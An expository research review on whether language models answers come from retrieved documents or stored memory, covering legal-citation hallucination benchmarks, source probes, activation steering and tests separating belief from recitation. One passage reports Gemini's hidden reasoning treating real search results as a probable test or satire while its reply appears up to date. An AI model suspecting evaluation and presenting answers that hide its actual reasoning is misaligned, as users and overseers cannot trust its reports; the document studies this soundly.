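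The quality of the document matters too. Jeripity Venkata compares two earlier experiments with seemingly contradictory results. In one, researchers replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models kept their trained answer about 47 per cent of the time. In the other, models were given fluent passages written to support a wrong answer, and changed their answers about 96 per cent of the time. A passage with a swapped name still contains details that fit the original, which may reveal the change. By the same reasoning, a fluent fake opinion should influence a model more than a genuine opinion with the parties' names replaced.

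Even irrelevant text can replace an answer the model learned in training. Jeripity Venkata cites a study of six models in which an unrelated passage had this effect in over 60 per cent of cases. If a model recognises *Zicherman* in a closed-book test but not after reading a search result, the page may contain no evidence against the case. A researcher can check by giving the model an unrelated page of similar length and seeing whether the answer changes as much.

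### Correct answers beside doubtful reasoning

Some products show the reasoning a model writes before its reply, and the two can conflict. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (jefftk, 2026), the blogger Jeff Kaufman describes asking Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro who leads the Department of War. Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it had written that the search results were dated 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice president, which "screams alternate reality or satire to me".

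Kaufman found similar passages in Gemini's reasoning for three other queries. When he asked about the leading language models, the reasoning described GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as fictional projections. When he asked about an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show* that the vice president had hosted, it described the search results as "almost certainly simulated" and suggested that the query was a test. Gemini treated even the current date in the prompt as evidence of a test. It then decided to answer as if the results were "current reality", with a disclaimer only if necessary.

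If that passage describes how Gemini produced its reply, Gemini repeated the search results without accepting them. Someone who saw only the reply would have thought Gemini was up to date.

Four transcripts from one user can show that this happens, but not how often. Kaufman chose them to illustrate a problem he says he sees often, and he adds that Gemini nearly always reaches a reasonable answer. All four come from a single model in February 2026, and Google has since released newer models.

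Visible reasoning is not a direct record of belief either. A model generates it like any other text, and the reasons it writes down may not be the ones that determine its answer. To Kaufman, Gemini seems convinced that it is 2024. But when Gemini was asked about surprising events of 2026, its reasoning listed a wrongly set clock, a request for predictions and "a future model with future data" as possibilities. A model with a settled view of the date would have less reason to produce so many competing explanations.

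A better test would remove the search results and the date, then ask questions that depend on the current year without stating it. A researcher could ask for the age of someone born in March 2000, or whether it is too late to buy tickets for an event in the summer of 2025. If the answers all fitted 2024, that would be evidence that the model had stored 2024 as the current year and that the search results had hidden this. The researcher could also test a court ruling issued after the cutoff by asking for advice that depends on the ruling, with and without the article that reports it.

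### Scores with and without documents

Researchers measure the effect of documents by asking a model the same questions without them (closed-book) and with them (open-book). *LLM Hallucinations* (2025), an article on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, describes such a test using US Supreme Court cases from 2025. The author had Llama 3.3 write 20 questions about each case, collected answers with and without web search, and used a Llama model to assess the answers given without search. According to the article, every model gave false facts 100 per cent of the time without search.

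That figure is not a usable error rate. The grading prompt labelled the closed-book answer the "incorrect answer" and the answer produced with search the "grounded answer", which served as the reference. The grader had to choose which of five types of hallucination the closed-book answer contained, with no option for a correct answer. The design would be worth repeating with an answer key prepared by lawyers and a grader who does not know which answers came from a search.

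Suzgun and colleagues offer a sounder comparison in their test on the day's news. The chatbots in this part of the study answered 89 to 97 per cent of the questions correctly with search and 51 to 61 per cent without it. All the events came after the models' training cutoffs, yet the scores without search were far above the 20 per cent expected from random guessing among five options. Like GPT-4o-mini in the test by Guo and colleagues, the models could apparently infer many answers from general knowledge and wording.

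An average score also hides how an individual answer changed. A document might turn a guess into a firm answer, or replace one firm answer with another. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *KScope*, separate these changes by asking each question many times. They used 20 paraphrases of a question, sampled 100 answers, and counted how many fell on each of three options. A series of statistical tests then assigned the question to one of five categories:

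1. If significantly more than half the answers are invalid, for example because the model refuses, the model's knowledge is absent.
2. If the valid answers do not differ significantly from an even spread over the options, knowledge is also absent.
3. Otherwise, the method looks for two options that are both ahead of the third.
4. If one of those two is significantly ahead of the other, knowledge is consistent. If not, it is conflicting.

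Consistent knowledge counts as correct if the leading option is right, and conflicting knowledge if either of the two leading options is right. For the invented case of *Lindqvist v. Gulf Meridian Airways*, the method might give these results. The counts are made up, and the right answer is "invented".

| "Real" | "Invented" | "Real, but under another name" | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 33 | 31 | Absent |
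| 45 | 45 | 10 | Conflicting correct |
| 45 | 10 | 45 | Conflicting wrong |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | Consistent wrong |
| 4 | 93 | 3 | Consistent correct |

Entropy, a simpler measure of uncertainty based on how widely answers are spread, would miss some of this. It is about 1.37 bits whether the split is 45–45–10, where two answers are tied, or 60–20–20, where one is clearly ahead.

Xiao and colleagues applied the method to nine models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 2 to 70 billion weights. They used two sets of medical questions and two of general ones. Adding a passage that supported the right answer increased the share of consistent correct knowledge for every model on every set. The gain was largest for general questions that require combining several facts, and smallest for comparisons of cancer treatments. Occasionally, the passage increased the share of absent knowledge,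 probably because its length confused the model.

Larger models had more consistent correct knowledge than smaller ones in the same family, and the passages narrowed the gap. Two models can therefore perform similarly with passages even though one has much more knowledge stored in its weights. The features of a passage that predicted a successful correction, such as its length and relevance, ranked differently for questions a model consistently got wrong than for other questions. Xiao and colleagues suggest that correcting a firmly held false belief may take a different kind of passage.

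Every passage in this experiment supported the truth, so a model that accepted the passage and one that merely copied from it would both be labeled consistent correct. Suppose a fake web page moved the answers about *Lindqvist* from the first row of the table to 97 votes for "real". *KScope* would then label the model's knowledge consistent wrong, but in a new conversation without the page, the answers would return to the first row. The label describes how the model answers while the page is in its context, and doesn't show whether the model has stored a belief.

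### Retrieval in legal tools

Legal research companies have promoted retrieval as a cure for invented cases. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested this between March and May 2024 by putting 202 legal questions to Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and to two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They had registered the questions in advance so that they could not pick ones to suit the results. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement, and found that the three tools hallucinated 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Lexis+ AI did best overall, answering 65 per cent of the questions accurately. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60 per cent.

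All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval. But on only the questions each system answered, the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the legal tools differ from GPT-4 in more than their access to documents. The researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have led it to answer when it should have declined. The products have probably changed since 2024, so the rates are more useful as evidence about how retrieval fails than as a guide to current tools.

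The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that a different judge had decided, probably because the search matched the name "Luther". The answer left the question's false premise uncorrected and attached a real case to it. A lawyer who checked only whether the case exists would have missed the error.

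A citation also does not prove that the answer came from the cited document. Magesh and colleagues describe how a tool can retrieve irrelevant pages, produce the right answer anyway, and credit it to one of those pages. Their example is a correct statement about the right to same-sex marriage that cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. The statement must have come from somewhere else, most likely the model's weights. Removing the cited page and asking again would show whether the answer depended on it.

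The Princeton study *Who Checks the Citations?*, which also measured how often GPT models invent authorities, provides a more recent comparison. Its researchers took 1,000 excerpts from real appeals briefs filed before 2022 and inserted errors into half of them, such as non-existent citations and altered quotations. They added 300 descriptions of rulings that language models had written. They then asked five models to find the errors, with and without tools for searching the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. These are the results on the 390 test excerpts, in per cent:

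| Model | Errors found, no search | Errors found, with search | Flags that were right, no search | Flags that were right, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 82.8 | 42.9 | 47.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.5 | 65.3 | 27.8 | 20.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.9 | 57.7 | 17.5 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38.7 | 59.8 | 28.1 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 15.6 | 15.1 |

Every model found more errors with search. Gemini also raised more false alarms, so only a fifth of its flags were right. The search version also let the models work in up to 30 steps and keep a written record of their verdicts, so the gains do not come from the documents alone. The researchers call this record a "belief state", but it is text in the context, not a belief in the sense used here. In about a tenth of its runs, GPT-5 repeated a successful search in slightly different words, and when the new search found nothing,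 this sometimes unsettled a verdict it had already reached.

With search, GPT-5 caught every non-existent citation in the test. The researchers had created these by changing the volume, page or series to implausible values, so a more plausible fake might be harder to catch. *Varghese* was more like another type of error in the test, in which the name and the page reference belong to different cases. GPT-5 caught 97.1 per cent of those.

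The false alarms show that a model can mistake a gap in a database for evidence that a citation is wrong. The test included 129 correct citations for which CourtListener returned no result. Qwen3.5-27B flagged 65.9 per cent of them as errors and GPT-5 flagged 24 per cent. In one instance, GPT-5 got no result for a 1996 decision, but then searched the wider web and found a court document that reproduced the citation. If a model with search calls a case fake, the case may just be missing from one database, and the same model might not have called it fake without search.

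### What the comparison measures

Comparing a model's answers with and without a document measures the effect of adding that document. For a question q about a court case and a document d, the effect is

Δ(d) = P("real" | q, d) − P("real" | q)

where the first term is the probability of answering "real" with the document in the context and the second is the probability without it. A value near zero can mean that the document had no influence, or that the model was already giving the same answer. It helps to use several documents, including an unrelated one and one that contradicts the others. The following probabilities are made up:

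| Document in the context | *Zicherman* (real) | *Lindqvist* (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Unrelated page | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Page that describes the case as real | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Page that describes the case as fake | 0.35 | 0.06 |

For *Lindqvist*, the page describing the case as real raises the probability by 0.17 over no document, but by 0.31 over an unrelated page. The larger figure is the better estimate of the effect of the page's content, since the unrelated page lowered the probability. With the supporting page, the two cases look almost the same, and a user who saw only those answers could not tell that the model had any information of its own about *Zicherman*. With the contradicting page, the cases differ again, with *Zicherman* falling to 0.35 and *Lindqvist* to 0.06. This would fit Jeripity Venkata's finding that answers about better-known facts are harder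 to change.

None of these numbers shows whether the model believes the page. A model that accepted the page about *Lindqvist* would answer "real", but so would one that treated the question as a request to summarise the page, and Δ would be the same for both. Activation studies try to determine whether an answer came from the context or the weights, but even a clear result wouldn't show whether the model had accepted the answer as true.

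Changing the task gives more information than repeating the question. With the page still in the context, a researcher can ask the model whether a lawyer should cite *Lindqvist*, whether a court clerk would find it, and what the model would answer from its own knowledge. A model that is only reporting the page should hedge or change its answer on some of these questions. Consistent answers to all of them would still be weak evidence of belief, because models often answer as if the claims in a prompt were true, whether or not they believe them, and beliefs set by a prompt tend to change under questioning.

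## Reading from activations whether an answer came from context or memory

If a model answers that *Lindqvist* is real both with and without a web page in its context, the answer it gave with the page could have come from the page or from memory, meaning the model's parametric knowledge. Some researchers record the model's activations while it answers and train a small classifier on them, called a source probe, to distinguish the two sources.

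### How a linear probe works

The simplest source probe is a linear probe. A model processes text in successive stages called layers, and each layer produces a list of activations for every token (a word or piece of a word). Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers. The researcher picks a layer and a token, such as the first token of the answer, and calculates

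p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations and w is an equally long list of weights, which belong to the probe and not to the model. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The bias b is a single number that shifts the total up or down, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The result p is the estimated probability that the answer came from memory, and 1 − p is the estimate for the context.

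Suppose there were only three activations, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe had w = (0.8, −0.4, 1) and b = −1. The total would be 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives p ≈ 0.82, so the probe would label the answer as coming from memory.

The researcher finds w and b using answers whose source is known. A training program adjusts w and b, but not the model, until p is high for answers from memory and low for answers from context. The researcher then tests the probe on answers not used in training. One can picture w as a direction in the space of activations, and w·h measures how far the activations lie along it.

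Researchers used such probes to look for linguistic properties long before they used them to identify the source of an answer. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's shortcomings. A probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes one check, which is to assign labels to words at random. If the probe fits those labels too, its success with the real ones is little evidence that the activations encode the property.

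A more basic limit is that high accuracy shows only that a classifier can read the information from the activations, not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting models, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

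### Examples with only one possible source

A source probe needs training examples of known source, which are hard to get because a model often has the same fact in both places. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, created a procedure called AttriWiki that turns Wikipedia passages into examples with only one possible source:

1. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini picks up to three names from each passage, leaving out numbers and specific dates.
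2. The researchers test whether the model under study can recall each name. They use a dialogue in which one speaker has forgotten the name, a direct question, and a text that breaks off just before it. One success is enough to count the name as known.
3. If the name is known, GPT-4o-mini removes every mention of it from the passage, so the model has to supply it from memory. If it is unknown, the name stays and GPT-4o-mini removes a different one.
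4. The passage ends with a cue such as "The [description] is called", and the researchers record the activations while the model completes it.

A model with a recent training cutoff may be able to name Castel as the judge in *Mata v. Avianca*. If it can, a passage about the case with his name removed is a memory example. A passage that names the judge in an obscure ruling is a context example if the model cannot name that judge without it.

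Brink and colleagues made 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained three classifiers. The first applied the formula above to the last layer only. The second applied it to a weighted average of all the layers, and learned how much each layer should count. The third fed such an average into a small neural network, which can also pick up nonlinear patterns. No Wikipedia article appeared in both the training and the test examples.

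They report macro-F1. For each source, F1 combines the share of its answers that the probe found with the share of its labels that were right, and macro-F1 averages the two sources. A perfect probe scores 1 and a coin toss about 0.5. These are the ranges across the three models:

| Classifier | At the first token of the answer | At the last token of the name |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.84 | 0.85–0.90 |
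| Weighted average of layers | 0.91–0.92 | 0.94–0.96 |
| Small neural network | 0.92–0.93 | 0.95–0.96 |

The neural network added little, so a linear probe can detect most of what distinguishes the sources. The probe that averaged layers relied mainly on the middle and upper-middle ones.

Without further training, this probe also correctly identified the source of 92 to more than 99 per cent of answers on two other sets of questions. Each SQuAD question comes with a passage that contains the answer, and Brink and colleagues kept only questions that the model could not answer without the passage. WebQuestions has no passages, so the answers had to come from memory. A probe that only detected whether a passage was present would also do well on this test, so they paired questions the model could answer from memory with unrelated passages. The probe still classified 92 per cent of these answers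 as coming from memory.

Wrong answers were also more common when the probe indicated that the model had used the wrong source. Errors were up to about 70 per cent more common when the model needed its memory but drew on an irrelevant passage, and about 30 per cent more common when it needed the passage but drew on memory. These are relative increases, so an error rate of 20 per cent would rise to 34 or 26 per cent. Many answers from the right source were still wrong.

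### What the probe may be detecting

The wording of the passages partly reveals whether an answer came from context or memory. Brink and colleagues trained two classifiers on the text of the passages alone, and these scored 0.65 to 0.67. Passages in the memory group contained more general encyclopedic words, such as "countries", probably because models tend to recall well-known things. Some of the probe's success could therefore come from the topic, but its score of 0.96 is too high for these cues to explain all of it.

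The baseline leaves out a simpler cue. In AttriWiki, the passage contains the name when the answer came from the context but not when it came from memory. A program that searched the passage for the model's answer would therefore label nearly every example correctly without any activations. The two text classifiers could not do this because they saw only the passage, not the model's answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found a similar problem with probes that predict whether an answer is correct. Ten simple features of the visible answer matched or outperformed the activations.

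The probe might therefore be detecting repetition of a name from earlier in the text. Brink and colleagues tested this on Llama with decoys, passages on an unrelated subject that contained the right answer. The linear probe's accuracy fell to 72 per cent and the neural network's to 54 per cent, close to guessing. The linear probe evidently detects more than repetition, but repetition accounts for part of its performance. A page that mentions *Zicherman* in passing, without confirming that the case is real, could mislead the probe in the same way.

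When the model could answer a question from memory and the passage also contained the answer, the probe attributed 87 per cent of the answers to the context. Brink and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the probe does more than detect whether the model has a fact stored. Nobody knows whether the 87 per cent is accurate, because there is no independent record of which source the model used. Most searches about a well-known case have the same problem. With *Zicherman*, for example, the model already has information about the case and the page agrees with it, so there is nothing to check the probe's label against.

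### Probes trained on conflicts

One way to label an answer's source when both context and memory are available is to make the context contradict what the model remembers. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts such as "OneDrive is owned by Toyota. OneDrive is owned by". They labelled the answer as context if the model continued with "Toyota", and as memory if it continued with the answer it had given without the false sentence ("Microsoft"). They discarded all other answers. Linear probes on four models, with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, predicted the label with up to 87 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best results came from the middle layers, at the words that state the relation ("is owned by").

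As Brink and colleagues point out, these labels mix up where an answer came from with how the model settled a conflict. Every prompt has two possible answers, one from the context and one from memory, and the label records which one the model gave. Its choice depends partly on how familiar the subject is. Tighidet and colleagues found that the subjects of memory answers appeared more often in a large collection of training text than the subjects of context answers. A probe could therefore score well by detecting familiarity. Applied to court cases, it might label answers about landmark decisions as memory and answers about obscure ones as context, even when every answer came from the context.

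Tighidet and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover cases without a conflict, where the page matches what the model has memorized. Such cases are probably the most common, since Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that knowledge conflicts are rare in text that search systems actually retrieve.

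Brink and colleagues tested both kinds of probe on conflict prompts. Their AttriWiki probe, trained without conflicts, scored 0.77 to 0.81, while the conflict-trained probe scored 0.64 to 0.76. The training examples may not be the only reason for the difference, since the two probes also read different tokens and combined layers differently. On questions about companies and their products, the AttriWiki probe did worse than the conflict-trained probe for Qwen (0.63 against 0.76), which Brink and colleagues attribute to a lack of such facts in its training data. They also say that the AttriWiki probe still needs testing on legal text.

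Editing the documents is another way to create a conflict. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) looked for answers that gave a number, usually a year, that also appeared in the retrieved passages. They replaced the number with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. If the answer changed to the false number, it had depended on the passages, and if it kept the original, it had come from memory. Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, 1.2 to 15.7 per cent of the classifiable answers came from memory. These answers usually included a citation too, except in the two smallest models.

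Even here, the result depends partly on how the model handles conflict. For a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, the share of answers attributed to memory was 4.6 per cent when the false year was 2 to 5 years off and 16.3 per cent when it was 120 to 200 years off. The researchers introduced the false year after the model had given its original answers, so it cannot have affected where those answers came from. The model must have rejected implausible edits more often than plausible ones.

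The same experiment shows that a model can have a fact stored without relying on it to answer. The Qwen model could produce 220 of the answers without any passages, yet 191 of those changed when the passages changed. Abbas and colleagues also tested whether the models' output probabilities reveal an answer's source. With the passages present, the probabilities identified the source no better than chance in five of the six models. The useful signals came from the run without passages, or from comparing probabilities between the two runs. They did not test activations, so it is unclear how well a source probe would do on these answers.

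A probe would also have to be very accurate to be useful when so few answers come from memory. Suppose 80 of 1,000 answers came from memory, and a probe identified each source correctly 92 per cent of the time. It would label about 74 of the memory answers as memory, but also about 74 of the 920 context answers, so about half of its "memory" labels would be wrong.

### Changing the activations

Another approach is to look for the activations that determine whether the model follows the context or its memory. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* that a single direction largely determines this. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on prompts that contained a false statement ("The capital of France is London"), a question about it, and an instruction to use only the context or to ignore it. They then searched layer 16 for a direction along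 which changing one number could switch the answer between London and Paris.

After finding the direction, the researchers removed the instruction and set the value along that direction themselves, to 6 for context and −6 for memory. The model gave the right answer in both settings for 83 per cent of the questions, compared with 95 per cent when it had written instructions. The same method worked for 73 per cent of the questions in the ordinary assistant, which hadn't had the extra training.

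This shows that the direction can control the answer. An unedited model might still choose between sources in some other way, and the direction might work only for similar questions. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) tested both possibilities with directions for the authority of a claim. The prompts presented the same false claim with either high authority ("The grass is definitely purple") or low authority ("There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple"). The models followed the claim much more often when it was presented with high authority. A claim about *Lindqvist* might likewise affect the answer differently if it came from a court's own website rather than an anonymous forum post.

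To find the direction, they used prompts in which the claim was true, so that there was no conflict to settle. At each layer, they averaged the activations over the high-authority prompts (μ_H) and over the low-authority prompts (μ_L) and took the difference:

d = μ_H − μ_L

Dividing d by its length gives a direction s of length 1. The position of a prompt's activations h along it is z = s·h. Shih and colleagues then went back to the false claims and exchanged this one number between the two versions of a prompt. For the low-authority version, the new activations are

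h′_L = h_L + (z_H − z_L)s

and everything at right angles to s stays as it was. They made the exchange in both directions, at eight layers. Because z_H and z_L both come from normal runs, the exchange tests variation that occurs naturally in the model. Adding a large multiple of s, by contrast, could push the activations to values they never reach by themselves.

Let p_H and p_L be the shares of high- and low-authority prompts for which the model followed the claim. Let p_L←H be the share for low-authority prompts after they received the high-authority number, and p_H←L the share for the reverse exchange. The result is

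gap closure = [(p_L←H − p_L) + (p_H − p_H←L)] / (p_H − p_L)

Suppose the model followed the claim for 90 per cent of the high-authority prompts and 14 per cent of the low-authority ones. If the exchange raised the lower figure to 40 and reduced the higher one to 64, gap closure would be (26 + 26)/76, or 68 per cent. The formula adds the two effects, so a complete reversal would score 200 per cent, and a score of 68 per cent means that each exchange moved the rate, on average, about a third of the way toward the other group's rate.

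On questions about colours, gap closure was 68 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, 56 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 30 per cent for OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Random directions had almost no effect. Stricter controls used directions that imitate how real activations vary. The effect in Qwen was seven times that of the strongest of these controls, but it was only 1.2 times as large in Llama and barely larger in OLMo. The evidence that authority itself causes the effect is therefore much stronger for Qwen.

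Shih and colleagues next tried a direction from one type of question on another, using questions about colours and about what objects are made of. These are the gap closures for Qwen, in per cent:

| Questions | Direction from colour prompts | Direction from material prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 74 | 21 |
| Materials | 9 | 57 |

A direction worked far better on the kind of question it was found with than on other kinds. A direction that Shih and colleagues found with colours might therefore do little for questions about court cases, and a researcher would need to find a new one from legal prompts. The numbers along a direction carried over more easily. When they kept the material direction but inserted numbers from colour prompts, gap closure was 68 per cent.

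### Readable but not used

The clearest gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses came from questions about US states and countries. A direction found with one set of questions separated high-authority from low-authority prompts in the other set almost perfectly, but exchanging the values along it had almost no effect on the answers at any of Qwen's 28 layers. Shih and colleagues changed only one layer at a time here. Changing several together might have had more effect, because single-layer exchanges had smaller effects on the colour questions too. Still, a probe could detect perfectly whether a page about *Lindqvist* sounded authoritative even if that information had no influence on the model's answer.

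Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, found a similar split between prediction and control. They gave models a passage that agreed with the model's own answer or one that contradicted it, and measured how the activations differed. In one test with Llama, the size of the difference predicted which source the model would follow with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Movement along the main direction of the differences scored only 0.59. But when they changed the activations by equal amounts, that direction was better at switching the source without disturbing other answers, so the best signal for a source probe may be the wrong one to edit.

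*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports the same kind of mismatch inside the probes. The features that mattered most to a probe overlapped only weakly with those that affected the model's behaviour. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed its reading but not the model's behaviour.

The parts of a model may not have fixed roles either. Earlier research divided attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, into "context heads" and "memory heads". *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) ranked a small Gemma model's context heads by their effect when a single sentence contradicted the model. Two of the top four had the opposite effect when the contradiction was a coherent paragraph. A probe trained on one-line contradictions may therefore misread the model's response to a full, fluent fake opinion.

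### Asking the model where its answer came from

A user could also ask the model where its answer came from. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied what determines the reply to that question in four models with 7 to 32 billion weights. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a question such as "What is the capital of France?", and then had to say whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge.

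While a model processes text, it caches some of its activations for use with later tokens. The researchers edited this cache after the model had answered a question and before they asked it where the answer came from. Replacing or removing the document in the cache never changed the model's report. They then compared two runs that had the same question and answer, but one had a supporting document and the other an irrelevant one. When they copied the cached activations for the question and answer from one run to the other, every report changed to match the run the activations came from. The report therefore depends on something the model stored while answering, rather than on rereading the document.

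It is less clear what the model stored. After reading "The capital of France is Paris", the models named the document as the source of their answer, although they could also answer without it. The stored state may record that a relevant document was available, that the model used it, or both. Afendulev and colleagues do not claim that such reports are accurate in general. A model's report that its "yes" about *Zicherman* came from a web page may show only that the page contained the answer.

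### Commercial products and long searches

All these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. They also used short answers, often a single name, colour or year. A paragraph about a court case can take the parties from a web page and the legal background from memory, so labelling the whole paragraph as one or the other would be wrong. Brink and colleagues say their method struggles when an answer contains no clear name to examine.

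Users and outside researchers cannot run a source probe on a commercial chatbot because they have no access to its activations, but the developer could. Brink and colleagues spent $2.33 on GPT-4o-mini to extend their data to Qwen, and needed at most about 10 hours on one graphics processor for each model they probed. However, each model needs its own probe, and updating the model may require new training data and a new probe.

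There is little evidence on long searches, in which a model reads many pages and writes its own queries. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) raises the possibility that such a model first guesses an answer from memory and then searches for pages to confirm it. For example, a model might recall the name *Zicherman*, search for it and find the decision. The final answer would match the page, and a source probe might label it as coming from context, although the name came from memory.

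A source probe also has only two labels, and an invented case such as *Varghese* fits neither. The probe would still assign one of them, and "memory" would make the invention look like recall. With a real case, "memory" could mean that the model repeated a sentence from its training text, and "context" doesn't show whether the model accepted the statement on the page. Researchers test whether a model treats a statement as true with separate truth probes, which they train on different labels.

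## Telling belief from repeated training text

When a source probe labels an answer about *Zicherman* as coming from memory, several things could lie behind it. The model may have reproduced a sentence from its training text, or put a fact it learned there into new words. It may only have recognised the name. Or it may believe that the case is real, and rely on that whenever a question depends on it. Each possibility has its own test:

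| What the model has | What it does with *Zicherman* | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word recall | Continues a sentence from the opinion exactly | Give the opening of a passage and compare the continuation with the original |
| Recall of a fact in new words | Names the airline however the question is put | Paraphrased and reversed questions |
| Familiarity | Treats the name as one it has met, perhaps without recalling anything else | Comparison with matched invented names, or features in the activations |
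| Belief | Accepts that the case exists, rejects the denial, and uses the case where it matters | Denials, and inferences that appear in no training document |

### Memory for wording and memory for facts

Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, separated the first two rows by training models on documents about fictional events. GPT-4o invented 100 events and expanded each into a structured sheet of people, places and details. From each sheet it wrote news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts, along with questions about them. The researchers tested models only on questions that GPT-4o had failed to answer without seeing the document.

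They then continued training base models from the Llama and Gemma families on a mix of about 5 per cent fictional documents and 95 per cent ordinary web text. To measure memory for wording, they gave a model the start of a document and checked whether it produced the last 50 tokens exactly. Before the continued training, the models almost never did. To measure memory for facts, they used multiple-choice questions that were not part of the training.

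The models learned least from the sheets, even though the sheets stated the facts most plainly. Models trained on them quickly memorised the text, but their answers improved less than those of models trained on the varied documents. Before the latter models memorised their documents, they also went through a period of getting better at predicting other documents about the same events. A model that has seen one summary of a ruling thousands of times might therefore recite it but fail a simple question about the ruling, while a model that has read a news report, a blog post and a brief might answer the question without being able to recite any of them.

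Variety may be only part of the explanation. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that there were also few sheets, so the models saw each sheet far more often than each document.

Their other main result complicates the use of multiple-choice questions. In one version of the experiment, they left a third of the events out of training. Accuracy on questions about those events rose almost as much as on questions about the events the models had read about. The models had evidently learned something general about the fictional documents, such as which kinds of detail tend to appear in them. A researcher who trained a model on invented airline cases would need to hold some cases back, and count only how much more accuracy improved on the trained cases than on the held-back ones.

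### Reworded and reversed questions

A model can also fail a question about a fact that is in its weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first gave a model the original article up to the point where the answer appears, and had it either continue the text or answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable answers to either task were right. They counted it as known only if the model also passed four questions without the article, two wordings in the original direction and two in reverse.

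GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. Recall was worst for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least-viewed Wikipedia articles and 99.5 per cent of those from the most-viewed. It could directly recall 63.3 per cent of the encoded facts from the least-viewed articles and 84.6 per cent from the most-viewed. If the same is true of legal text, a model may have stored an obscure district court ruling and still be unable to name the judge when asked.

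Rewording made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. So the paraphrase test may be too easy for large models, since many of these facts probably appear in training text in dozens of wordings.

Language models can learn a relation in one direction and fail to answer a question that runs the other way, which researchers call the reversal curse. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of encoded facts when asked directly and 74 per cent when asked in reverse. But reversed multiple-choice questions were no harder, and step-by-step reasoning reduced GPT-5's gap from 9 points to 2. The model had apparently stored the link but had trouble producing the answer. So if a model answers a reversed question correctly, that is good evidence that it isn't merely reciting, but failure is only weak evidence that it lacks the fact.

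The reversed question has to be valid. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names in a statement often produces one that doesn't follow from it. For example, the fake *Varghese* opinion cites *Zicherman*, but *Zicherman* does not cite *Varghese*. "Who sued Korean Air Lines?" has many right answers, so it would need to include the court and the year to work as the reverse of "Which airline did Zicherman sue?"

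### Recognising a fact before producing it

A model only has to recognise a name to answer "Is *Varghese* a real case?", but it has to produce one to answer "Which decisions say that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the filing deadline?" *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) found that models learn to recognise a name well before they learn to produce it.

Researchers invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and wrote ten paraphrases of each. They trained eight open models on the paraphrases, two sizes from each of four families, with 3 to 14 billion weights. After each pass through the data, they tested whether the model could produce the answer, confirm the right answer and reject a wrong one. None of these tasks appeared in training. Every model went through a period when it could tell right answers from wrong ones but could seldom produce the right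 one. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the answers collapsed, while the ability to recognize them declined more slowly.

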